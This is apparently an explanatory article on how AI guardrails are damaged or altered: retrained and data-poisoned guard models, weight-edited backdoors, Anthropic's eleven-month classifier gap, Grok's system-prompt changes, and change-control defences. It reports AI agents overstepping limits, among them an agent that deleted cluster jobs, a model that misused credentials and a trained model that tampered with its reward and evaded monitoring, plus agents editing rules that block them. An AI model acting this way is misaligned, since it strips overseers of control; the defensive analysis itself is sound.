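TamperBench tests whether models still refuse and does not directly test separate classifiers. Tamper resistance in a separate classifier matters less against a holder who wants no guardrail, since that person can leave the classifier out. It could still protect a holder who wants the guardrail but damages it by accident. The refusal tests suggest that such accidents happen, since the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.35 after retraining on harmless data alone.

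### Retrained and poisoned guard models

A company may retrain a guard model so that it better understands medical or legal language. Ismail Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, retrained three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples and then gave each of them 20 harmful prompts. They also tried a remedy, an extra penalty during training:

total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss

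The safety loss grows when retraining shifts the model's internal numbers in the directions that separate harmful from harmless text. λ sets how much this loss counts. The table shows the share of harmful prompts each model refused.

| Guard model | Before retraining | After retraining | After retraining with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
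| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 25% |

These figures are weak evidence. With 20 prompts, each counts for five percentage points, so Llama Guard 3 improved by only two prompts. A program searched the replies for words of refusal, and it could not classify 90% of the original Llama Guard's replies. A purpose-built safety classifier is unlikely to miss 19 of 20 harmful prompts, so the program probably failed to recognise its verdicts. The training examples came from a general collection of instructions and answers, which teaches a model to respond to requests instead of judging them. A hospital adapting a guard model would more likely use medical texts labelled harmful or harmless, and the damage might be smaller.

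Granite Guardian's result looks more like a breakdown than leniency. After retraining, the measured distance between harmful and harmless prompts inside the model was zero, and none of its replies was a clear refusal or a clear answer. Testing the model on a few known prompts before deployment would reveal this. Without that test, everything would get through if the program that reads the labels passes unrecognised replies. The effect was milder in a larger test of WildGuard, where harmful prompts succeeded 17.1% of the time after retraining, up from 9.2%. The penalty brought this down to 3.6%, but it works only if the guard model's owner chooses to use it, so it is a remedy for accidental damage.

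Deliberate edits to the training data are harder to notice. Someone can poison a training set by adding falsely labeled examples that give the classifier a backdoor, a hidden exception that makes it allow harmful text whenever a secret phrase appears. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers on sets of about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples. About 32 poisoned examples were enough to create a reliable backdoor at each size, so a larger training set gave no extra protection. With training data similar to that of Anthropic's own classifiers, the backdoor worked in 67 of 100 tests with 32 poisoned examples and in all 100 with 128.

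Some of the poisoned classifiers also became easier to fool in general, which testers might have noticed. In other runs, including those with Anthropic's data, robustness fell only slightly. The runs with Anthropic's data were single trials. Bowers and colleagues also point out that human testers, who adapt their attacks, might notice weaknesses that fixed test sets miss. They suggest that companies restrict access to the training data. Spot checks are a weak safeguard, since a reviewer who reads 500 random examples from a set of 33,000 that contains 32 poisoned ones has only about a 38% chance of seeing any of them.

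Frequent retraining gives an editor more chances to alter a guardrail. When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it has a language model write many similar attacks and trains a classifier on them, aiming to respond within days or weeks. *Rapid Poison* (2026) tested data poisoning against this kind of rapid response. With 1% of the training samples poisoned, the classifier missed 87% of harmful requests that contained a hidden trigger. A company rushing to block a new jailbreak also has less time to check the new training data.

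Someone with access to the finished weights can edit a model without its training data. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) describes general-purpose language models editing the weights of other models directly. GPT-6 Astra planted a backdoor in a news classifier by changing 0.02% of its weights. The backdoor worked in every test, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, a difference of about 22 articles out of 7,600. The target models classified news articles and images, so the experiment does not show how easily the same edit would work on a guardrail. An accuracy test would probably not reveal such a change, but comparing the file's hash with that of the approved version would. A hash comparison would not reveal a backdoor created by poisoned training data, because the approved version would already contain it.

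## Guardrails and prompts altered inside AI companies

A single setting can stop a guardrail from protecting a whole class of traffic, which takes less planning than poisoning a training set. Anthropic disclosed such a case on 14 August 2026. It is one of several failures in the company's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month, a 186-page assessment of how its models might contribute to a catastrophe.

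### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic relies on people hired by outside vendors to talk to its models on human feedback platforms and rate the answers. In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the feedback platforms until April 2026.

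The traffic carried a flag that tells other software how to treat a request. Anthropic had meant this flag only for internal use. Exempting internal traffic can be reasonable, because staff who measure what a model knows about dangerous biology need to see answers that a filter would block. But the flag also turned off the record of what the classifiers flagged. This made the exemption worse than shadow mode, a trial setting in which a classifier scores traffic without blocking it.

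| Setting | Blocks harmful answers | Records what it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Yes | Yes |
| Shadow mode | No | Yes |
| Internal-use flag | No | No |

In shadow mode, an engineer could have seen flagged answers reaching contractors and asked why nothing had blocked them. With the internal-use flag, the platforms would have produced no alerts, just as if no contractor had ever asked about weapons. But some contractors were red-teamers, whose job is to try to get harmful answers out of a model, so months without alerts should have looked wrong. Regularly sending harmful test questions through the platforms might also have exposed the gap.

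The fault lay in the decision whether to run the classifiers. Nobody had to change their rules, weights or thresholds, and anyone who inspected them would have found them in order. In James Anderson's terms, the system did not always invoke its monitor.

Roughly 50,000 people had access through the platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, or some 400,000 a day. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. They had been vetted by the vendors, not by Anthropic. Anthropic now writes that many vendors could not have screened out even a "CB-1" threat actor, its term for people with limited resources who want a known chemical or biological weapon. In a footnote, it adds that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, and that a red-teaming job would have given them the access they needed.

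All 50,000 were therefore exempt in practice. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) listed manual vetting of exempted users among the company's protections. That vetting covered people Anthropic knew it had exempted.

### Searching the old conversations

Because the log was empty, Anthropic prompted Claude Sonnet 5, one of its later models, to check every message people had sent during the gap for harmful biology. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) and The Next Web report the same figure.

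| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of conversations that Anthropic calls potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be useful for either legitimate research or a weapon.

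The review is most convincing for the 62 transcripts that staff read in full and weaker for red-teaming, which Anthropic names in a footnote as a route to misuse. Red-teamers routinely ask for dangerous information, so requests from a colleague who actually wanted it would look the same. If three of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 22% chance of including any of them.

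The count of 1,197 also doesn't measure how often the missing classifiers would have acted. The final filter that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, it would have flagged about 66,500 of the 133 million exchanges. Much of the difference between 1,197 and 66,500 could have innocent causes, since one transcript may contain many exchanges and Anthropic counted only transcripts that Sonnet 5 rated high risk. Another possible cause is that the review covered what people wrote to the models, while the filter also reads the models' answers.

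Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the argument is that a model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon only through repeated work over weeks. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that long collaborations are probably more dangerous, but objects that a single conversation could make a large difference to someone stuck on one step.

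With an average of 2,700 exchanges per person, some contractors could also have spread a project over months of short conversations. Anthropic makes the same point elsewhere in the August report, where it argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days. According to ai.rud.is, the company's reason is that the steps towards a bioweapon can look harmless one by one and become recognisable only when an analyst reads them together. Someone who judged each transcript separately would miss such a sequence, so the finding of no clear misuse is less reassuring about projects split across many conversations than about single requests.

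Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating of the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons, from "very low but not negligible" to low. It admits that the February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The size of the increase is unclear because the labels have no numbers attached. thezvi complains that there is no strict definition of where "very low" ends and "low" begins.

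### A stolen key on the same platforms

In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic about a second problem. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a service. They could then use models for purposes outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, which was among Anthropic's most capable models and was not open to the public.

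The route stayed open for several weeks. Mythos Preview was available through it for about two weeks, with no biological classifiers to block requests. Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. thezvi accepts that the contractors probably didn't use the model for biological weapons, and worries more about distillation, which is training another model on a stronger model's answers.

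Without editing any guardrail, the contractors reached a place where one was already missing. This shows the weakness of attaching an exemption to a route instead of to a person. A laboratory with an approved exemption has at least gone through a check, but anyone who gets onto a route without classifiers has the same freedom as the staff for whom the company opened it. thezvi thinks there is a good chance that a person who claims to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers found a way around them and never needed a jailbreak. More testing of the classifiers against clever prompts would not reveal such a route.

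Both failures ended in the same month and on the same platforms, but The Next Web does not report whether the outsider's tip led Anthropic to the larger gap.

### Agents that started without permission checks

The August report also describes an AI agent that started other agents with a guardrail turned off. An Anthropic employee had given the first agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a large group of connected computers) that held very sensitive resources. The agent started the others to help. Instructions left over from earlier work made it use an option that skips permission checks, in which software asks for approval before an agent acts. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover this employee's use of AI, so it didn't cover the new agents either.

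One of the agents deleted a large number of jobs, the programs that people had running on the cluster, which is how staff discovered what had happened. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. On the feedback platforms, one flag had removed both the check and the record. Here the two problems had separate causes. The old instructions skipped the permission checks, and the record was missing because Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI.

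Whoever wrote the old instructions may have had a good reason. Permission checks slow an agent down, and an agent in an isolated test area can do little damage without them. The instructions became dangerous when an agent followed them on a sensitive cluster. Nobody had edited them, so a reviewer who looks only at new edits would have missed them.

Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the option. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

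### Changes to Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025, Grok behaved strangely in public three times after changes to its system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before each conversation.

A system prompt steers the model that writes the answer. It is not a safety evaluator, because no separate component compares the answer with the instructions. Editing the prompt tends to change what the model writes, but any classifier around the model still scores the output with the same weights and threshold. The Grok cases therefore show how easily people at a company could change important text on a live system, but they don't show that a guardrail was disabled.

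In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote on X that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. The company removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company acknowledged that the person had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person or explain the motive, and the public has only the company's account of what happened.

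The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so that anyone could examine them. It would also add checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock to catch problems that its automated systems missed.

These remedies address different weaknesses. Employees could bypass the existing review, and the new checks were supposed to enforce it technically. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders notice a bad instruction, but only if the published text is the one Grok receives. Constant monitoring can't prevent a bad change, but it can shorten the time it stays live.

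Less than two months later, on 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X. xAI said that an update to other code, which ran before the chatbot, had added outdated instructions. This time it did not blame an employee acting alone. Among other things, the instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Its replies to hateful posts could therefore become hateful too. The update was live for about 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline. The company then removed the old code and apologised.

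If xAI's account is right, an engineer could change Grok's instructions without opening the prompt file, because another program assembled the text that Grok received. Even a strict review of that file would not have been enough, and reviewers would have to check the complete text the model receives. A published prompt file can likewise be accurate and still omit lines that other code adds.

In some guardrails, editing the prompt is nearly the same as editing the evaluator. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, receives its policy in the system message. If the person who changed Grok's prompt in May had had the same access to a guardrail like this, they could have rewritten its definition of a violation without causing the odd replies about South Africa that alerted users.

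### Changes that the company approved

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's mid-2026 models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. The public can use Fable 5, which runs behind classifiers that block more than Mythos 5's do, while only invited organisations can use Mythos 5. Someone who switched off the extra classifiers would give Fable 5's users much of what Anthropic reserves for the invited organisations, without needing access to the weights.

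Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company edited this guardrail. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's written rules to allow more harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Before using the new version, it checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research biology. The new classifier blocks far fewer harmless questions than the one at Fable 5's launch.

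Anthropic deliberately loosened this safety evaluator. Biologists can use the announcement to complain if the company has drawn the line in the wrong place, but they can't use it to verify the test results, for which they still depend on Anthropic.

Fable 5 also contained a hidden safeguard, which Anthropic withdrew in June 2026. The company had the authority to make the change but had not disclosed it. Secrecy can make a safeguard harder for attackers to get around. But customers who don't know that a safeguard exists can't tell whether it has affected their results, object to it, or notice if somebody later alters it. A company can avoid most of these problems by disclosing that a safeguard exists and what it is for, while keeping the details of detection secret.

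### Intent, authority and visibility

The unplanned or unauthorised cases differ in who acted, whether that person had permission and how the problem came to light.

| Case | Intent | Authority | Who noticed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers off on feedback platforms | Apparently a mistake | Anthropic's own flag, used too widely | Anthropic | 11 months |
| Stolen API key | Deliberate misuse | None | An outsider | Several weeks |
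| Agents without permission checks | Accident | An employee's task, with old instructions | Staff, after the deletions | Not reported |
| Grok, February 2025 | To improve answers, according to xAI | Employee did not ask | Users | Not reported |
| Grok, May 2025 | Deliberate, motive unknown | Employee bypassed review | Users | Less than a day |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unintended result of an update | xAI reported no breach of its rules | Users and xAI | About 16 hours |

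No one has found bad intent in the case that lasted longest, the gap in Anthropic's filter. The contractors on the feedback platforms saw nothing odd, because a model answers ordinary questions the same way with or without its classifiers. Grok's replies in May and July were public and offensive, so thousands of people saw the fault within hours. There are few cases, and the Grok changes affected a prompt while the Anthropic gap affected a filter, so the comparison can't prove that visibility determines how long a fault lasts. But that explanation fits the example of the disabled test filter, which left 999 in 1,000 conversations unchanged.

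Whether someone had permission to make a change is also a poor guide to the damage it did. A lock that stops employees from acting alone would have helped against the Grok changes of February and May. It would not have stopped the internal-use flag if an engineer authorized to set up the feedback platforms had applied it, and a second person approving the configuration might not have known that "internal use" meant no blocking and no log. A name such as "disable biological classifiers and their log" would have made that hard to miss.

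The repairs were also unequal. xAI could undo a prompt change by restoring the old text, although the offensive replies had already spread. Anthropic could turn its classifiers back on, but this couldn't change the answers contractors had already received. It could only search for harm afterwards, which was possible only because it had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the 2026 review could have covered about one of the eleven months.

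### What disclosed cases can't show about frequency

Nearly everything known about these events comes from the companies responsible. Anthropic published its failures partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gaps, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The rivals may have no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have found some and not disclosed them. Counting disclosures would therefore make a company that reports its failures openly look more careless than the others.

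Even a candid company chooses what to publish. Before releasing the August report, Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 compare the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, with internal documents and messages. In its review, the model criticised Anthropic for leaving out entirely an incident it judged highly informative, and argued that the company could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The review was not independent, because Anthropic made the model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can now ask for an outside review but had not done so.

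Anthropic writes that the classifier gap makes it more likely that the company has similar problems it doesn't know about. thezvi describes one that Anthropic found soon afterwards, in the filters that were supposed to keep certain research transcripts out of its training data. These filters check training documents rather than a model's answers, but as with the classifier gap, their failure went unnoticed. Someone had misconfigured them, and they failed to remove the transcripts for several generations of models.

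Short failures are especially likely to go unrecorded. Suppose a company inspects all its guardrail settings once every 180 days. It is certain to catch a fault that lasts eleven months, but has only a 1 in 180 chance of catching one that lasts a day. If there were 180 one-day faults for every eleven-month fault, the company would find, on average, one of each, and might conclude that they were equally common. Inspections also miss faults in places they don't cover, and Anthropic's February 2026 assessment left out the feedback platforms.

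## Controlling and detecting changes

An inspection every 180 days finds long-lasting faults but misses most short ones, so a company also needs to control each edit before it goes live. Engineers call this change control: the rules and tools that set who may alter a live system, who must approve the alteration and what record it leaves.

### One edit from request to live use

Suppose the farm-supply shop complains that its chatbot keeps refusing to answer farmers' questions about storing pesticides. An engineer at the AI company proposes raising the input classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.60, the same edit that removed both false alarms in the earlier example.

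The company should already have limited who can make such an edit. Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access their work requires, and only for as long as they need it. If 12 of 3,000 employees can change thresholds, an intruder who steals a random employee's password has a 1 in 250 chance of being able to change them. But those 12 people still need their access, and an intruder who chooses a target deliberately will choose one of them.

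A second person then has to approve the edit, much as two officers had to permit a forbidden shot in Arkin's design. This stops an engineer who acts alone and often catches honest mistakes, but it fails if two people collude or if a busy reviewer approves whatever a trusted colleague sends. The approval should cover only the exact version the reviewer read. If the engineer later changes 0.60 to 0.80, the system should cancel the approval and require a new one.

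The approved edit enters the company's code history as a commit, a recorded change that the engineer signs with a secret key. Without the key, an intruder can't enter a change under the engineer's name. Someone who steals the key can make signatures as valid as the engineer's, so some companies keep signing keys on small hardware devices that can sign a file but never reveal the key.

Automatic tests then run the guardrail with the new threshold on a fixed set of requests. It now blocks seven of the ten harmful requests instead of nine, so the proposal fails, because no edit may lower this number. This rule works only if the engineer can't change the tests in the same edit. Suppose the engineer abandons the new threshold and instead retrains the classifier on more pesticide questions, so that harmless ones get lower scores. The retrained classifier passes, but the tests would not reveal a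 backdoor unless one of the test requests triggered it.

Next, a build system (a program that assembles software for release) packages the classifier's weights, rules and threshold together and signs the package with the company's key. If someone later swaps a file in storage, the signature no longer matches. An intruder inside the build system could get a valid signature on an altered package, so the build system needs protection as strict as the guardrail's.

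Each server checks the signature before it loads the package. An old package also passes this check, because its signature remains valid. If version 8 fixed a serious weakness in version 7, an intruder could bring the weakness back by reinstalling version 7. To prevent this, servers can store the lowest version number they may accept. An intruder with full control of a server could still skip the check, which is one reason for hardware attestation.

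The signature also covers only the package's contents. If the routing software reads an exemption flag from somewhere else, every server can hold an intact guardrail that never runs, as in Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap. The company can move such flags into the package or make the routing software accept only signed exemptions.

In a staged rollout, the new version first handles a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%, so a classifier that suddenly blocks everything affects few customers before somebody notices. A small trial is much less likely to expose a classifier that has become too lenient, and can even make it look like an improvement. With the shop's 5,000 harmless and 100 harmful questions a day, a 1% trial includes 50 harmless questions and one harmful one. If retraining has removed all false alarms but raised misses from 10% to 30%, wrongly blocked questions in the trial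 fall from ten a day to none, while misses rise only from 0.7 a week to 2.1.

If somebody finds a fault, the company rolls back to the previous version. This limits how long a bad edit stays in use, but it can't take back answers that users already have. Rolling back also conflicts with the minimum version number, because the servers would reject version 7 as too old. The company can solve this by releasing the contents of version 7 again as version 9, with a new signature.

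The normal steps for changing a guardrail may be too slow in an emergency, such as when it starts refusing every request from a hospital at 3 a.m. Companies often keep an emergency account that skips these steps, but anyone who takes over the account can skip them too. A company can reduce this risk if using the account triggers an alarm, access expires after an hour, and the only change allowed is a return to an approved version.

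### Anthropic's controls on weights and code

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes how Anthropic had put several of these steps into practice by May 2025. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. For code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires signed commits, extra reviews of some changes and a designated team to own the critical parts. It also checks signatures when it builds software, using the SLSA framework. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

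Anthropic applies the two-person rule to model weights and doesn't mention extending it to thresholds, exemption lists or other guardrail settings. Its security standard aims to prevent theft, which calls for partly different protections from tampering. For example, the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop an intruder from changing a threshold from 0.50 to 0.60, because that doesn't require copying any data out.

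Anthropic defines a basic insider as someone with no access to systems that process model weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access or can request it for a limited time. The standard covers basic insiders but not sophisticated ones or state-sponsored groups that specifically target Anthropic. By this definition, every employee who can use the two-person procedure is a sophisticated insider. The procedure may still stop one of them, or a thief who has taken over one account, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections as a whole would hold. The engineers who maintain a guardrail may well be sophisticated insiders too, since a classifier that reads a model's internal numbers has to run where the model runs.

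Anthropic has since widened some of these controls. According to its February 2026 *Risk Report*, the two-person rule applies to model weights and unspecified "other sensitive resources", and users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. A Claude model also compares the stated purpose of a code change with its effects, which might expose a threshold edit labelled as a spelling correction. Automatic tests also check that new code doesn't break security rules, such as a ban on two machines sending each other data. A company could write a similar test to check that no request reaches a model without passing its classifier.

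In its post of 31 August 2026, Anthropic says it has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists sabotage and manipulation of its models as dangers, along with theft. According to Blockchain News, the roadmap also shows that Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive records of critical development work and use AI to search them for insider threats.

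It is less clear how far protection against insiders has improved. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against everyone, including the chief executive. But the February report and an April 2026 risk update from Anthropic still leave sophisticated insiders out of scope. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry and explains that it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

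A review process can miss many flaws, as Anthropic found in 2026. In April, it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. These environments contain the tasks on which it trains models and the rules that score the results. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including scoring rules that a model could cheat and tasks that didn't work. Automated monitors had flagged some of the flawed environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings. Training environments are not guardrails, but a reviewer of guardrail edits could dismiss warnings just as easily.

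### A gate for outside models and data

A guardrail may contain parts from outside the company, such as a downloaded guard model or a public dataset. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a promotion gate for such parts, which is a checkpoint that a model, dataset or software package must pass before a company uses it for training or in a live service. The gate combines several kinds of evidence.

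| Input | What it contains | What it might reveal about a guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Training claims | Datasets, code, settings, hardware and logs of the training run | Someone trained it on a dataset the company hasn't approved |
| Release claims | Version, hash, file format, test results and the permissions it needs | It asks for internet access, which a classifier shouldn't need |
| Signatures | Evidence of who made the claims, tied to the hash of the file | The claims belong to a different file |
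| Scans | Results of a search for malicious code | Loading the file would start a hidden program |
| Runtime signals (optional) | Network connections, new programs and file changes during a trial run | It contacts an unknown server |

The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the part, and records the reasons. It quarantines parts that come with too little evidence. In one worked example, a team downloads a model with no named signer, in a file format that can run code during loading. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so a person can ask for a signature or a safer format. If a trial run in an isolated environment shows dangerous behaviour, the gate blocks the model.

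Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate. Their four-page paper contains the worked example and a plan for experiments with malicious software packages, malicious models from a public website and models with backdoors. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one check responds. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless parts, which will be needed to interpret the coverage result because a gate that quarantined everything would score 100%.

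Scans can't detect every backdoor, and truthful claims about training don't help if nobody knew the data was poisoned. The gate checks only changes that pass through it, so it would not detect a threshold that an engineer changed directly on a live server.

### Logs and traffic paths

Some edits will get past these controls, so the company also needs ways to detect them. An append-only log accepts new entries but lets nobody change or delete old ones. A hash chain helps enforce this, but an intruder who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. If the company regularly copies the latest hash to a separate system that the guardrail's administrators can't edit, an auditor who recalculates the altered chain will find that it no longer matches the copy.

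A record of approved changes won't include changes that someone made by another route. To find them, a program can regularly compare the hash of each server's rules, weights and settings with the hash of the approved version. It can also compare the number of requests the model answered with the number of verdicts the guardrail recorded. If the model answered 10,000 requests in an hour and the guardrail recorded only 9,600 verdicts, then either 400 requests went unchecked or 400 records are missing. This comparison works even if nobody knows how the 400 requests reached the model, as long as the program counts requests at the model itself.

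Records don't help if nobody acts on them. thezvi writes that models in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that the company didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review the old runs. Anthropic says it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams saw unauthorised communication between models in late May but nobody escalated it.

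The company also needs an inventory of every path by which a request can reach a model, such as its website, app, cloud partners, contractors' platforms and staff tools. The inventory should record which checks run on each path and who can change them. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists the company's models and the services that offer them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was available directly from Anthropic and through three cloud platforms. According to the list, Anthropic didn't monitor the use of Claude Gov, its version for national security work. The list has no entry for the human feedback platforms.

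To compile an inventory of access paths, it is safer to start at the servers that run the model and list every account and key they accept. Asking each team what it runs will miss any path the teams have forgotten. Paths through other companies need the same attention. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have more than one person review code changes and to control who approves a deployment.

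### Test probes

A test probe is a request that a working guardrail must block, so a probe that gets through reveals a fault. Suppose a share p of traffic bypasses the guardrail, and the company sends n probes along randomly chosen paths, using each path as often as real traffic does. One probe misses the gap with probability 1 − p, and all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one probe finds the gap is therefore

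1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this gives about 95%.

| Uncovered share of traffic | 30 probes | 300 probes | 3,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If a gap affects a fraction p of requests, the company needs about 3/p probes for a 95% chance of finding it. For a gap that affects one request in 10,000, that is about 30,000 probes.

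The probes have to be requests that a working guardrail blocks practically every time. If it misses even 1% of them, 300 probes will produce about three false alarms. The company should check the guardrail's own verdict as well as the chatbot's reply, because a well-trained model may refuse a harmful request even when its classifier is off. Clear-cut probes don't reveal a small change in the threshold, so the set should also include borderline requests, such as the harmful ones that scored 0.53 and 0.58 in the earlier example.

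The formula stops being useful if the company sends probes only down the paths that it knows. Suppose 1% of traffic comes through a forgotten contractor platform without a guardrail, and the company sends all its probes through the website and the app. No probe can reach the gap, so the chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0

however large n is. The guardrail would block a million probes out of a million, and a manager could easily mistake this for proof that every request is checked.

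The company can include unlisted paths by picking real requests at random as they arrive at the model and sending a probe with the same account and routing settings as each one. The probes then follow every path in use, in proportion to its traffic. But if the program that picks the requests skips traffic with an internal-use flag, it will miss the kind of gap that Anthropic had. Sampling also can't find a path that nobody has used yet, so the company still needs the list of accounts and keys.

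Anthropic now recommends that outside organisations running cybersecurity evaluations on its models do a similar test. Before an evaluation, they should check that the test environment is sealed and have the model try to escape under close human supervision.

### AI agents as editors

AI agents now write much of the code that goes through these controls. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), the share had been in the low single digits in February 2025. The May figure covers all merged code, so it doesn't show how much of the guardrails' code Claude writes.

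An agent should not be able to approve edits to the evaluator that judges its own actions, even though it may propose good ones. Suppose an agent has to tidy a database, and a guardrail rule blocks one of its commands. If the agent can approve edits, the quickest way to finish may be to change the rule. A strong tendency to complete tasks is enough to lead it to do this, even without a hostile aim. The changed rule then applies to later tasks, including ones where the command would do real damage.

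Anthropic has found signs of this tendency in its own models. In its April 2026 update, it reported that Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and ordinary norms to get around technical obstacles. In February, it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had very rarely tried to force changes into the main version of a codebase, or used login credentials in ways the user had not intended.

In an experiment Anthropic described in August, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its reward function, the rule that scored its work, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. None of the publicly available models they tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved to that degree. The experiment therefore shows what faulty training can produce rather than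 how Anthropic's products normally behave.

A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a second person when reviewing edits. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one edit out of 100. A reviewer who misses one mistake in ten, independently of the agent, lets through one harmful edit per 1,000 edits. If the reviewer is the same model and misses nine in ten of the agent's mistakes because it tends to make them too, it lets through nine per 1,000.

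Anthropic uses Claude to review code changes, but only people can approve them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that looks for bugs in nearly every proposed change at the company. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The company also estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

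Human approval has weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. If total review time stayed the same, a change that once got 40 minutes of review would get five. Anthropic conceded in February that its employees' review of agents' commands appeared weak, probably because nearly all the commands were harmless and people had become less careful. Most users also let agents change code without asking each time.

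For such commands, Anthropic is moving away from human approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that an automated check will review each action in the company's coding tool by default, and claims that the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in Anthropic's own tests. Those tests don't establish who should approve edits to an evaluator. An agent may issue hundreds of commands a day, while a company may change a guardrail only a few times a week, so a person has time to read each edit closely.

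The company has to enforce that approval through access rights, because an agent may ignore an instruction. The agent's account should be able to propose an edit but not approve or release it, change the tests, or change who can approve edits. The person approving the edit should also confirm it with something the agent cannot use, such as a physical security key. Otherwise, an agent working on an engineer's computer might be able to approve its own edit in the engineer's name.

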